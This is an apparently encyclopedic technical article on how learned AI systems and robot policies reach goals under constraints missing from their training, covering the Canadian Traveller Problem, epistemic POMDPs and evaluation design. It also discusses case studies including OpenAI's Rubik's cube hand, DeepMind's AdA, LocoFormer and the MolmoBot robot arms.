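# Planning by AI systems around constraints absent from their training data

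## What it means to plan around a constraint never seen in training

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal from a starting situation. Older planning programs search through a description of the problem that a person wrote. Most current systems instead learn how to act from examples. A robot controller learns from simulated attempts at a task, while a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, learns from an enormous body of writing. These systems depend on their examples, and eventually they meet a constraint that none of the examples contained, such as a closed road or a safety rule that forbids the tool the usual method needs.

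Planning around a constraint means reaching the goal without violating it. If a road is closed, a delivery robot that drives through the barrier has not planned around the closure, and neither has one that parks in front of it and waits. Whether a learned system can reach the goal within the constraint depends on what its training left out and how it learns of the constraint.

### Plans, and limits on plans

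A planning problem consists of a set of states (the situations the world can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the state resulting from a given action in a given state, and a goal. Programmers often write the actions, starting state and goal in a formal notation called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A plan is a list of actions. A policy is a learned rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed, so unlike a fixed list, it can respond to new observations.

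Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It uses the same elements, with a numerical reward in place of the goal, and practitioners call the resulting problem a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines both the MDP and its partially observable variant, the POMDP, where the policy receives an observation that may leave out part of the state, such as the contents of closed cupboards in a kitchen.

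A constraint is a limit that rules out some actions, states or whole plans. Most constraints can be written as C(plan) ≤ d, where C assigns a number to a plan and d is the largest number allowed. For a fuel limit, C adds up the litres burned and d is the size of the tank. For a forbidden tool, C counts how often the plan uses the tool and d is 0. For a rule about order, such as switching the oven off before opening it, C counts how often the plan breaks the rule and d is again 0. A constraint changes the system's plan only if it binds, meaning that it rules out the plan the system would otherwise have chosen. For example, a ban on left turns doesn't bind if the driver's route already has no left turns.

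### What "absent from training" can mean

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples came from, along with how often each occurs. A situation outside that range is out-of-distribution. It may have a familiar feature to an unfamiliar degree, combine familiar features in a new way, or be a new kind of situation.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate degree and combination with a simulated world that has adjustable friction and gravity. During training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two familiar values in an unfamiliar way. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 puts both quantities outside their trained range. Adding a side wind to a simulator that never had wind would introduce a new kind of limit, because no parameter in training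 corresponds to wind.

Of these conditions, Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordered scale (to values between the trained ones) as probably the easiest and extrapolation to new, unordered categories as the hardest. They doubt that standard reinforcement learning will succeed zero-shot (without training on the new task or setting) on tests that involve extrapolation, because nothing in the training process gives a policy a basis for treating an entirely unseen value correctly.

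The related phrase "no direct access to real-world data" also has several meanings. It can mean that the system trained in a simulator, a program that imitates physics. Running the resulting policy on a physical machine is called sim-to-real transfer. Kirk and colleagues treat the simulated and real environments as one large collection, with the simulated ones used for training and the real ones for testing. Domain randomization varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training to try to make the real world look like one more variation. The phrase can also mean that the system trained on synthetic data, program-generated examples such as shortest routes across an invented map. Or it can mean that the system trained on filtered text, which is ordinary human writing with particular facts removed. A model trained on filtered text lacks those facts but has read a great deal about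 the real world, so it starts with far more knowledge than a controller trained only in a simulator.

Simulators learned from existing data carry a further risk. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, points out that they are only ever approximately correct and can be badly wrong outside their training distribution. A constraint can therefore be missing from both the simulator and the experience of the policy trained in it.

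### A closed road

Suppose a map has five places, and each stretch of road between neighbouring places has length 1. One route from A to D goes through B and has length 2. The other goes through C and then E and has length 3. A system trained to take the shortest route from A to D has learned to go through B, because the stretch from B to D was open in every training example. After training, the stretch from B to D closes.

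A system that stored only the route ("from A to B, from B to D") has no alternative and fails, even if it was warned about the barrier. A system that stored the map can delete the B–D road and search again. If it is warned at A, it takes the other road, which has length 3. If it only discovers the barrier at B, it travels 1 to B, 1 back to A and 3 along the other road, for a total of 5.

The constraint is harder to identify if no barrier goes up and vehicles that use B–D just arrive late, or are fined a week later. The system then has to work out from the trip totals which stretch of road is responsible, and one trip may not be enough to tell. A planner can therefore learn of a constraint in full and in advance, at the moment it breaks the constraint, or only from the consequences, and the same map is less useful in each successive case.

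Computer scientists have studied the barrier version since around 1990 as the Canadian Traveller Problem, supposedly named after drivers whose roads were blocked by snow. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, give the standard form, in which a traveller has the whole map but up to k roads are blocked, and the traveller can see a blockage only from one of the road's ends. The usual measure is the competitive ratio, which is the distance travelled divided by the distance the traveller would have covered knowing every blockage in advance. In the example above it is 5/3. If there are k + 1 separate routes of equal length L, all blocked at the far end except the one the traveller tries last, the traveller covers 2L for each of the k failures and then L, so the ratio is 2k + 1. No strategy without random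 choices can guarantee a lower ratio across all maps.

Even with a map, a planner needs a way to choose its route when it meets a blockage. The natural method is to recompute the shortest remaining route each time, as a satellite navigator does. Chernyshev and colleagues construct a street grid where this method performs badly. The start and the destination are three blocks apart, the traveller turns up a side street at the first blockage, and each crossing street turns out to be blocked when the traveller reaches it. With 20 blockages the traveller walks 41 blocks, although a 5-block detour was open on the other side. Their own method gives the traveller a distance budget and doubles it only when it runs out. On grids of this type, it keeps the worst-case ratio of distance walked to the shortest open route to the order of the square root of k, where k is the number of blockages, and they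 prove that no deterministic strategy can improve on that order.

The stored map is a simple case of a world model, an internal representation that predicts what actions will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among others. Whether a system trained only to act well learns a map or a bundle of routes is partly a mathematical question. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An observer can recover the environment's transition rule by setting the agent a series of goals and working backwards from the actions it picks. The original proof assumed a fully visible environment, and *General Agents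 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states, chance events and less general agents.

This result is partly encouraging for the closed road, because a system that travels well between all pairs of places cannot have stored only a few routes. But the model that the proof recovers describes the roads as they were in training, with B–D open. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will act on a version of that model with B–D closed.

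### Why training data alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose the map has one more road, from A through F to D, also at a cost of 3. No road ever closed in training, but now a flood closes B–D. In one possible world the flood also covers C–E, and in another it covers the road through F instead. Both worlds produce the same training data, because the data contain no flood, so a learning procedure must produce the same policy in both (or the same odds over policies, if it involves chance). If that policy sets out through C with probability p and there is time for only one attempt, the system arrives with probability at most 1 − p in the first world and at most p in the second, so in at least one of them its chance of arriving is no greater than a half.

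More training data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a larger network, because neither provides information that distinguishes a world with the constraint from one without it. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning in general, noting that one can easily design collections of environments in which an agent cannot succeed in the new ones without strong knowledge of them.

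So when a system does succeed, it got the missing information from somewhere. It may have relied on a prior assumption, for instance that closing one road leaves the others as they were. It may have learned something at test time, from a sign at A or by turning back and trying again. Or it may have recombined things it learned from separate sets of examples, such as that floods spare high ground and that C–E runs along a ridge. Recombination is a form of transfer, the use of what a system learned on one set of tasks to do better on another, and people tend to have it in mind when they call a system intelligent. It still depends on the assumption that the parts behave the same way together as they did separately, which could fail if, for example, the ridge road has a tunnel that floods.

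### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, turned this uncertainty into a problem on which a policy can be scored. They begin with a prior, P(M), which assigns a probability to each world M that might be the real one. Updating the prior on the training evidence D gives a posterior, P(M | D), over the worlds that still fit the evidence. For each test episode, one world is drawn at random from the posterior and stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the policy sees only the current state s, so even a fully observable task becomes partially observable because of what the system has not learned. Ghosh and colleagues call this construction the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" meaning to do with knowledge). They prove that a policy's expected score in it equals its expected score at test time, provided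 that the real world was drawn from the prior.

Their illustration is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map at the gate or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, reading the map is always better because the robot can learn those particular maps perfectly. Ordinary training therefore teaches it to read maps and never to peek. In new zoos it misreads some maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, peeking would have worked better, but training gave it no reason to learn to peek.

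The road map shows the same thing in numbers. Let q be the probability, given everything the system has learned, that B–D is closed today. Trying B first costs 2 if the road is open and 5 if it is closed, an average of 2 + 3q. Going by C always costs 3, so the better choice switches at q = 1/3. Now suppose the system can pay 0.3 at A to phone the highway office. The call wastes 0.3 whether B–D is open or closed, because the best route in each world is fixed. Yet at q = 1/3 the average cost is about 2.63 with the call and 3 without it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are sub-optimal in every world consistent with what the system has learned. Training that rewards only the best action in each known world will eliminate such actions.

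The best test-time policy also usually needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which world the system is in. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game in which a program names the item of clothing in a picture, losing a point for each wrong answer until it gets one right. A standard algorithm learned to give its most confident answer and, when that was wrong, repeated it on every later turn. A variant that ruled out failed answers did much better on new pictures, although the two had performed equally well in training. Adjusting to a new situation while acting in it, through memory, reasoning or further learning, is called test-time adaptation.

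How much a policy can gain by adapting depends on the task. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language model reasoning with a small example in which four equally likely candidate answers sit at the ends of a branching tree. A fixed policy has an expected score of 1/4, while a policy that backs up after each failure and tries another branch has an expected score of 1. *ECHO* (2026) proves that for every depth d there is a task that a belief-tracking policy solves with certainty but that any policy ignoring its beliefs solves with probability at most 2^(1−d). Both are existence results on tasks built to show the gap. In the tree example, a wrong guess gives the policy information and leaves the task solvable. In the *ECHO* task, a wrong choice means failure, so the policy can't learn from its mistakes and must use what it has already observed to choose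 the right action at each later turn.

Measured gains are smaller. Ghosh and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each of four games from Procgen, a suite of video games with endlessly generated levels. Their method trains several policies on overlapping subsets of the levels, so that disagreement among the policies indicates an unfamiliar situation. It beat a standard algorithm on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaced the more or less random behaviour when policies disagreed with a policy trained only to explore. This raised success on unseen mazes to 83%, from a previous best of 66%. The paper also shows that giving an agent memory is not always enough. An agent with memory, trained on 128 mazes with hidden walls, solved 85% of them but did about as well as random movement on new ones.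 It had probably used its memory to recognise which training maze it was in.

The epistemic POMDP assumes one fixed world about which the system is ignorant. In meta-reinforcement learning, by contrast, the environment really is a distribution over many tasks, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) explains. Household robots fit the assumption of a single unknown world well. *Align While Search* (2025), for example, treats the layout of objects in a home as a hidden quantity that a language-model agent must infer by acting. The guarantee, though, holds only if the prior includes the world the system actually encounters. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by the likelihood of the evidence, so a world that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the system observes. The prior will usually give some weight to a familiar quantity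 slightly out of range, but it may give none to a wholly new kind of limit, and then the calculation does not help. The Procgen results do not test this case, since the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones.

### How researchers test for it

In the simplest design, the experimenter trains a system on some values of a physical quantity and tests it on held-out values. Jeen trained agents on simulated bodies whose mass and damping were 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, then tested them at 1.0 times normal, between the trained values, and at 2.0 times, beyond them. The design is precise, but it can only test quantities that the simulator already includes.

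Renaming, or obfuscation, replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary strings while keeping its structure the same. It adds no constraint, but it separates systems that use the problem's structure from those that rely on familiar words. This helps show whether a system that succeeds with a new rule is planning or recalling.

To inject a rule, the experimenter adds one restriction to a task the system already handles. This method is appealing because the same problem exists with and without the rule.

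New environments, such as unfamiliar levels, unfamiliar tools, or games without instructions, change more at once. In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) had policies solve physical puzzles with tools the policies had never used. The researchers reserved about half of the tools for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. The policies also received recordings of how each new tool behaves. Without these or similar information, the task would have been hopeless, for the same reason as in the flood example. Kirk and colleagues note a weakness of randomly generated environments: the researcher controls only the random seed and can hardly check that a test level contains anything new.

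A score from any of these designs means little without an unconstrained baseline, which is the same system's result on the same problems without the constraint. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as performance on training environments minus performance on test environments, and they warn against reading it alone, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of zero. The baseline should also match the constrained test in difficulty. In the road example, the permitted route has three stretches where the old one had two, so part of any drop in score may come from the longer plan rather than the closure. The constraint must also rule out the old plan, which would otherwise pass the new test.

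An automatic plan checker executes each plan step by step. It confirms that each action is possible when it is reached and that the goal holds at the end, then computes C(plan) and compares it with d. It should report missed goals and broken constraints separately, since a single success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that stopped at the barrier from one that drove through it. It also helps to run a conventional search program on the test set first and remove problems that have no valid plan.

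Contamination is the presence of test problems, or closely similar ones, in the training data. It is easy to check for when a policy is trained in a simulator, because the experimenter wrote the simulator. When a language model is trained on much of the public internet, outsiders can seldom list what its training data contains, so they have to use problems written after training ended, newly generated problems, or existing problems with the names changed. These methods reduce the doubt but don't remove it, because a newly generated puzzle can still closely resemble many published ones.

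A human baseline shows whether the task can be solved from the information supplied, which matters most when nobody states the constraint. It does not put people and models on an equal footing, because people have a lifetime of assumptions about doors, liquids and gravity, while a model has assumptions learned from text and whatever its harness provides. The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. The same model can score differently with different harnesses, so a comparison with people should state which harness the model used and how many attempts each side had.

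## A robot hand trained only in simulation

In October 2019 the AI company OpenAI released a video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. The neural network that moved the fingers had learned to do so entirely in a simulator. The researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, strapped some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a stuffed giraffe. They had not trained the network on any of this, but the hand still managed to turn the cube. The system is old for the field, but *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes in unusual detail what the simulator varied and how the network responded when conditions changed. Later systems apply the same mechanism to other bodies and tasks.

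### What the network controlled

A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the moves that would solve the cube and passed them to the network as subgoals. Each subgoal was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. The network chose how to move the hand's 20 motorised joints to achieve each one. In a footnote to OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, the developers explain that they wanted to concentrate on perception and dexterity, which were the difficult problems for machines.

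This limits what the hand can show about planning. The policy learned to adapt its control of the fingers, so if a strap around two of them rules out some grasps, it may find others. But it did not choose the sequence of moves, so if someone had glued one face of the cube in place, it could not have looked for a solution that left that face alone.

Three cameras and a second neural network tracked the cube's position and orientation, and a motion-capture system tracked the positions of the fingertips. In most trials, sensors inside a modified cube measured how far each face had turned. The policy received no measurement of friction or weight and no information about the strap. It could detect the strap only from differences between the movements it commanded and the movements that followed.

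Training used reinforcement learning. The policy earned 5 points for each subgoal it reached, lost 20 for dropping the cube, and earned or lost smaller amounts as the cube moved towards or away from the target position. Over several months it gained about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

### Automatic domain randomization

No simulator reproduces a Rubik's cube exactly, because the pieces rub, flex and lock against one another in ways that are hard to measure. Akkaya and colleagues made only a rough attempt to match the simulated cube to a real one and relied on domain randomization instead. In the ordinary version, a researcher chooses by hand the range over which each physical parameter varies in simulation. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide, it may never learn the task.

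Automatic domain randomization (ADR) sets the ranges during training. Every parameter, such as the cube's size or the delay between a command and the finger's response, has a lower and an upper limit. At the start both limits equal a single value, based on measurements of the real robot, so there is only one simulated world. The program then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one parameter and one of its two limits at random, and sets the parameter to exactly that limit. It draws all the other parameters at random from within their current ranges.
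2. It runs the policy in the resulting world and counts the subgoals achieved before the policy drops the cube, runs out of time or reaches the maximum of 50.
3. Once it has 240 such counts for the same limit, it takes their average. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the limit outward by a small fixed step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inward. Otherwise it leaves the limit where it is.
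4. It discards the 240 counts and starts collecting again.

These edge tests alternate at random with ordinary training runs, in which every parameter takes a value from inside its range. Testing at the edge matters because a policy could fail at one end of a range and still score well on average across it.

ADR changes the range of cube sizes in small steps. The simulator calculates the cube's size as 5.7 cm × e^(0.15λ), where λ is the number that ADR controls. Each step changes λ by 0.02, so one widening adds about 0.3% to the largest cube. By the end of training, the cube's size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, and reaching the upper limit alone took a net total of about 49 widenings. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (Earth's is 9.8), and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

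Akkaya and colleagues summarise the breadth of training in one number, which they call ADR entropy. It is the average, over all d parameters, of the logarithm of the range's width:

H = (1/d) Σ ln(upper limit − lower limit)

The best cube policy trained at H = 0.479, while the team's hand-chosen ranges came to at most −0.569 on the same scale. The difference is about 1.05, and since e^1.05 is about 2.9, the typical range under ADR was nearly three times as wide.

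ADR can only widen the ranges of parameters that the programmers put into the simulator. To cover effects that nobody had modelled, the team added disturbances with no particular physical meaning, using a small neural network with new random weights for each run. The network altered the finger commands and pushed on each piece of the cube. The team also tried training such a network to make the policy fail, but the random networks helped more when the policy moved to different simulated conditions. The team attributed this to the greater variety of disturbances from the random networks.

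### From the simulator to the real hand

The cleanest comparison of ADR with hand-chosen ranges comes from an easier task, turning a plain block to a requested orientation. Two policies, one using ADR and one using manual ranges, trained for 14 days each with otherwise identical settings. On a standard simulated test, the manual policy did slightly better, averaging 42.5 successes out of 50 against 40.5 for the ADR policy. On the real hand, the manual policy did much worse, averaging 2.7 successes against 13.3 over ten trials each.

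For the cube, the team used one fixed scramble that takes 26 quarter turns to solve, the most that any scramble can require. Including flips, the hand had to complete 43 subgoals. It started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving the scrambled cube and easier to set up. Each policy had ten attempts.

| Policy | How it sensed the faces | Mean subgoals achieved (of 50) | Half the scramble | Whole scramble |
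|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months (second best) | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months (best) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months (best) | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The widely quoted success rates of 60% and 20% represent six and two attempts out of ten. They also depend on where the thresholds fall. Two of the six attempts ended exactly at the halfway mark of 22 subgoals, and one attempt stopped at 42, one short of the full scramble. With equal training, ADR raised the mean only from 1.8 to 3.8. The successful policies had trained for months, at a larger scale and with repeated changes to the network and the simulator, so the table doesn't show how much of their success came from ADR alone.

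Akkaya and colleagues state that they did not quantify the tests with the glove, the straps, the giraffe or the blanket, so there are no counts with which to compare the strapped hand and the free one. They report that the hand could still perform several turns and flips under each condition, even when the blanket hid the hand and cube. OpenAI's announcement goes a little further, claiming that the hand managed most turns and flips, though below its best performance.

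It is also unclear how far these conditions lay outside the training distribution. Training had never included a glove, but it had varied the friction of the fingers and the size of their parts. The giraffe was also new, though random disturbances had pushed the cube about during training. The straps were probably the most unfamiliar, because the published list of randomizations includes changes to the limits of individual joints but nothing that ties one finger's movement to another's.

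### How memory reveals the physics

The policy contained an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one moment to the next. The hidden state serves as memory and changes while the hand is working, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the policy pushes the cube with a finger and the cube slides further than it would with average friction. If the hidden state retains information about this, the policy can push more gently next time. No programmer wrote a rule for this adjustment. During training, most physical parameters stayed fixed throughout each run, so the first few seconds provided evidence about the rest, and a policy that used it scored higher. This is close to the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues, except that here the developers built the set of possible worlds themselves.

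OpenAI argues that ADR in particular should produce this kind of learning. A network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every world if the variety keeps growing, and no single fixed behaviour works in all of them, so the policy has to learn how to adjust to whichever world it is in. The argument depends on both premises. If some cautious grip works almost everywhere, a policy can score well without adjusting.

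To test whether the policy adjusted, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which it had to flip the cube 50 times. In undisturbed trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4, and the policy was much more likely to drop the cube early on. In three separate experiments, the team interfered after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

- Wiping the hidden state made the next flip slower, after which the times came down again. The policy hardly ever failed after a wipe, probably because the cube was already sitting well in the hand.
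- Redrawing all the physical parameters, with the hidden state left intact, also slowed the next flip. This time failures rose as well. The hidden state still reflected the old physics, and movements suited to that physics went wrong in the new one.
- Freezing a randomly chosen joint produced a sharp rise in failures, followed by a gradual decline. The policy never quite caught up with trials in which the joint had been frozen from the beginning, and those in turn never matched trials with an intact hand.

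The timings are stronger evidence than the failure rates. If trials in difficult worlds fail early, the remaining trials are the easier ones, and even a policy that learns nothing will seem to improve. Akkaya and colleagues avoided this problem in the timings by including only trials that reached all 50 flips. They could not do the same for failures, so some of the decline in the failure rate after a joint froze may come from the worst cases dropping out.

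The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's hidden state whether a physical parameter was above or below its average, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. At the start of a run, the network did little better than guessing. Within seconds it was right more than 80% of the time about the cube's size, but only 50 to 60% of the time about its mass, which is consistent with the policy retaining what affects its task. On the block task, accuracy for size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest training to 83% for one with much broader training. Broader variation in training therefore seems to have led the policy to gather more information while acting. These results show only that the hidden state contains the information, but the disturbed trials suggest that the policy used it.

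### Hidden rules in a virtual world

Unlike the cube policy, which adjusted its movements but never had to find a new sequence of steps, DeepMind's AdA ("adaptive agent") had to find new sequences. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes training AdA in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An XLand task combines a landscape containing objects, a game that sets the goal, and sometimes other players.

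For AdA, the developers added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The task can hide an entire rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation that triggers it. AdA is always given the goal, unlike players of ARC-AGI-3, a more recent set of games in which both the rules and the goals are hidden. If the goal requires a purple cube and AdA combines the wrong pair, the ingredients may disappear, which reveals the constraint but leaves no way to finish.

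It can do so because each task comes in several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials but AdA's memory does not, so AdA can use what it learned from a dead end in the first trial during the second. In training, AdA had between one and six trials per task, drawn from a pool of 25 billion tasks (50,000 landscapes times 500,000 games). A program kept selecting tasks at the edge of AdA's ability, on the same principle as ADR. The memory was a Transformer, which can look back at individual earlier moments, whereas an LSTM compresses them into a running summary.

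Bauer and colleagues tested AdA, with its weights fixed, on 1,000 tasks it had not trained on. They compared its score in the last trial with that of a copy trained further on those same tasks. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. In one task, wrong combinations of objects disappear. AdA spent its first trials on this task trying different pairs, then repeated the right combination more efficiently in later trials. By the eighth trial, its score was close to the copy's.

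The 1,000 tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they test new combinations of familiar parts. A second set of 30 hand-designed tasks differs somewhat more from the training tasks. Human players and AdA improved at similar rates from trial to trial, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA solved some tasks that the humans could not, probably because those tasks demanded difficult control.

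In a task called Spacer Tool, the player must use one object to move another. Humans solved it, but AdA did not. Bauer and colleagues note that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. AdA had trained on a vast number of tasks and could test hypotheses about which objects combine, but this did not lead it to use an object as a tool. AdA could often learn from first-person demonstrations, but in early tests with human demonstrations, the developers found that these could not overcome the limits of the task distribution.

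After training with at most six trials per task, AdA kept improving up to about 13 trials and then stopped. When the developers raised the training maximum to 24 trials and lengthened the memory to match, it kept improving in sessions of more than half an hour. Lengthening the memory without also lengthening the training sessions made no difference.

### Walking on damaged legs

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, applies the same mechanism to physical machines. The researchers trained a single walking policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. None copied a commercial model exactly. The policy receives no description of its body and has to infer it from how the body responds to commands. Its memory can cover up to 18 seconds, compared with a few hundred milliseconds for most earlier walking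 controllers. The memory also survives a fall, so a failed first attempt can inform the second, as in XLand.

The team tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten real robot designs absent from its training, each in 1,000 randomized environments. The score is the distance covered towards a target, scaled to a maximum of 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A version with the same training but an older type of memory, a GRU, averaged 0.37. Another version, which received an accurate description of the robot's body but had only a short memory, averaged 0.78. That version scored lowest on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where it got 0.07 and LocoFormer got 0.87, then 0.96 with practice.

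Liu and colleagues also doubled the strength of the physical randomization, so that many test conditions fell outside the range used in training. They measured how long generated robots stayed upright in six-second runs, with 50,000 runs per setting. All four body types stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt first. This is adaptation outside the training distribution, measured on an adequate sample, though the test conditions differed from those in training only in degree.

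The more striking tests were on real robots. When the team locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two to three seconds. When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to step, then went back to rolling once the wheels were released. They fitted another robot with stilts. They also cut off a robot's lower legs, and it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before moving forward with large swings of its thighs. A robot balancing on two legs with no ankle motors fell in its first trial and walked steadily in its third.

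Liu and colleagues describe these as demonstrations and give no success rates, so a reader can't tell how often the robot coped with the locked knee. Some of the conditions were also newer to the policy than others. Training included both wheeled and walking robots, with wide variation in motor strength, so a robot with locked wheels can use a gait the policy already has. Three-legged walking is a better test because the generator produced no three-legged robots, though training had varied joint limits and disturbed the robots as they moved.

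### Successors in 2026

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) compares two forms this memory can take. One policy maps recent history straight to actions, as the cube policy did, while the other first estimates the properties of its own body and then acts on the estimate. On altered bodies, the policy with explicit estimates generally did better, and it came close to a policy that received the true values. It formed its estimate in less than half a second, and on a real robot it adjusted its gait after someone placed a 5 kg load on the robot's back. This approach is presumably less general, since the estimate can only describe properties that the designers chose to include.

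Robot arms have begun to use history in the same way. The policy in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) receives a record of what the robot recently saw and did, and adapts without any change to its weights. The developers found that a policy with access to its past actions can learn simply to repeat them, which works until the recent past is unusual and adaptation matters. To counter this shortcut, they randomly varied which parts of the history the policy saw in training. The maze agent of Zisselman and colleagues seems to have misused its memory in a similar way.

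### Coverage or adaptation

Wide variation in training could help in two ways. It might widen the training distribution until the gloved hand or the damaged robot falls inside it, so that one tolerant behaviour works everywhere. Or it might teach the policy to work out what has changed and respond. More variation should improve results under either explanation, so the rise in the hand's scores with ADR entropy is not evidence for one over the other. The same is true of Bauer and colleagues' finding that AdA did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million.

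A better test keeps the policy the same and changes only its memory. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends running one trained policy with context that matches the situation, with context that doesn't, and with none. A policy that relies on tolerance alone should perform equally well in all three cases. The cube experiments of 2019 come close to this design. Undisturbed trials had a matching memory, trials with redrawn physics had a mismatched one, and wiped trials had none. The results differed, and the mismatched memory caused more failures than the empty one. This is good evidence that the policy adapts, at least in simulation and with physics drawn from the ranges used in training.

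LocoFormer provides a second kind of evidence. The GRU version had the same range of training and did far worse on new robots, so that range alone would not explain the gap. But the GRU may have been a weaker learner that never mastered the training robots either, and the comparison is less decisive without its scores on those robots.

However, an agent that can adapt still depends on its training. Bauer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents of this type can learn Bayes-optimal strategies. The prior in such a strategy comes from how often each kind of world appeared in training, so the agent has little basis for considering a kind that training left out. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) likewise states that a robot's use of context depends on relationships it learned during training. AdA's failure with the tool is consistent with this dependence on training.

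The two explanations are therefore at least partly compatible. Training can teach a general procedure for identifying the situation, and the coverage of that training then determines which situations the procedure can identify. LocoFormer's results with doubled randomization suggest that the procedure can work somewhat beyond the trained ranges. How far it extends to new kinds of constraint is much less certain.

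A direct test would leave one kind of failure out of training entirely, then measure the policy's success on that failure with its memory intact and with its memory wiped. The frozen-joint trials on the simulated hand come closest to this. A frozen joint is not on the published list of randomizations, though it may be only an extreme case of something familiar, because training shifted the joints' limits and varied the strength of the motors. The policy recovered part of its performance, and there were enough trials to measure the recovery. Akkaya and colleagues did not wipe the memory after freezing the joint, so it is unknown how much of the recovery depended on what the policy had learned about the damage.

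## Robot arms trained on synthetic data alone

The strap on the hand and the locked knee limited what the robot's own body could do. For an arm that tidies a table, most limits lie in the surroundings, such as a shelf that blocks the gripper from above or a bowl that it must not touch. Developers have generally trained such arms on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, supplemented with simulated data. In 2026 several groups used simulated data alone, and their arms still worked on real tables. Most of their tests changed the objects and the rooms but still let the robot carry out the plan it had learned.

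### MolmoBot's simulated demonstrations

In March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a family of robot policies called MolmoBot. Ai2 hypothesized that enough variety in simulated environments, objects and camera positions would close the gap between simulation and reality. The accompanying paper, *MolmoB0T* (2026), describes a program that produced 1.7 million demonstrations, about 5,700 hours of robot movement, without anyone steering the robots.

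Each demonstration takes place in a ready-made indoor scene. The program adds objects to handle and randomises the lighting, surface textures, friction and camera positions, within ranges that stay fixed, unlike those of automatic domain randomization. For a pick-and-place task it then does the following:

1. It loads a stored list of possible grasps for the object and ranks them.
2. It discards grasps in which the gripper would hit something and grasps the arm cannot reach, then takes the best of the rest.
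3. It moves the gripper close to the object, grasps it, lifts it, carries it above the container, lowers it and lets go.
4. If the object slips or the grasp fails, it starts the movement again from the beginning. If an episode needs more than three retries, it throws the episode away.

The program also adds random errors of up to 2 cm to the movements, so that the demonstrations include recoveries from slightly wrong positions. The program has access to the exact position of everything in the scene, which the policy trained to imitate it lacks.

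The main policy receives current images and images from about half a second earlier, taken by a camera on the wrist and another near the table. It also receives the arm's joint angles and a written instruction such as "put the banana in the black bowl". It outputs the next 16 sets of target joint angles. The arm carries out eight of them, which takes about half a second, and the policy then computes 16 more from new images. Researchers call this kind of policy a vision-language-action model.

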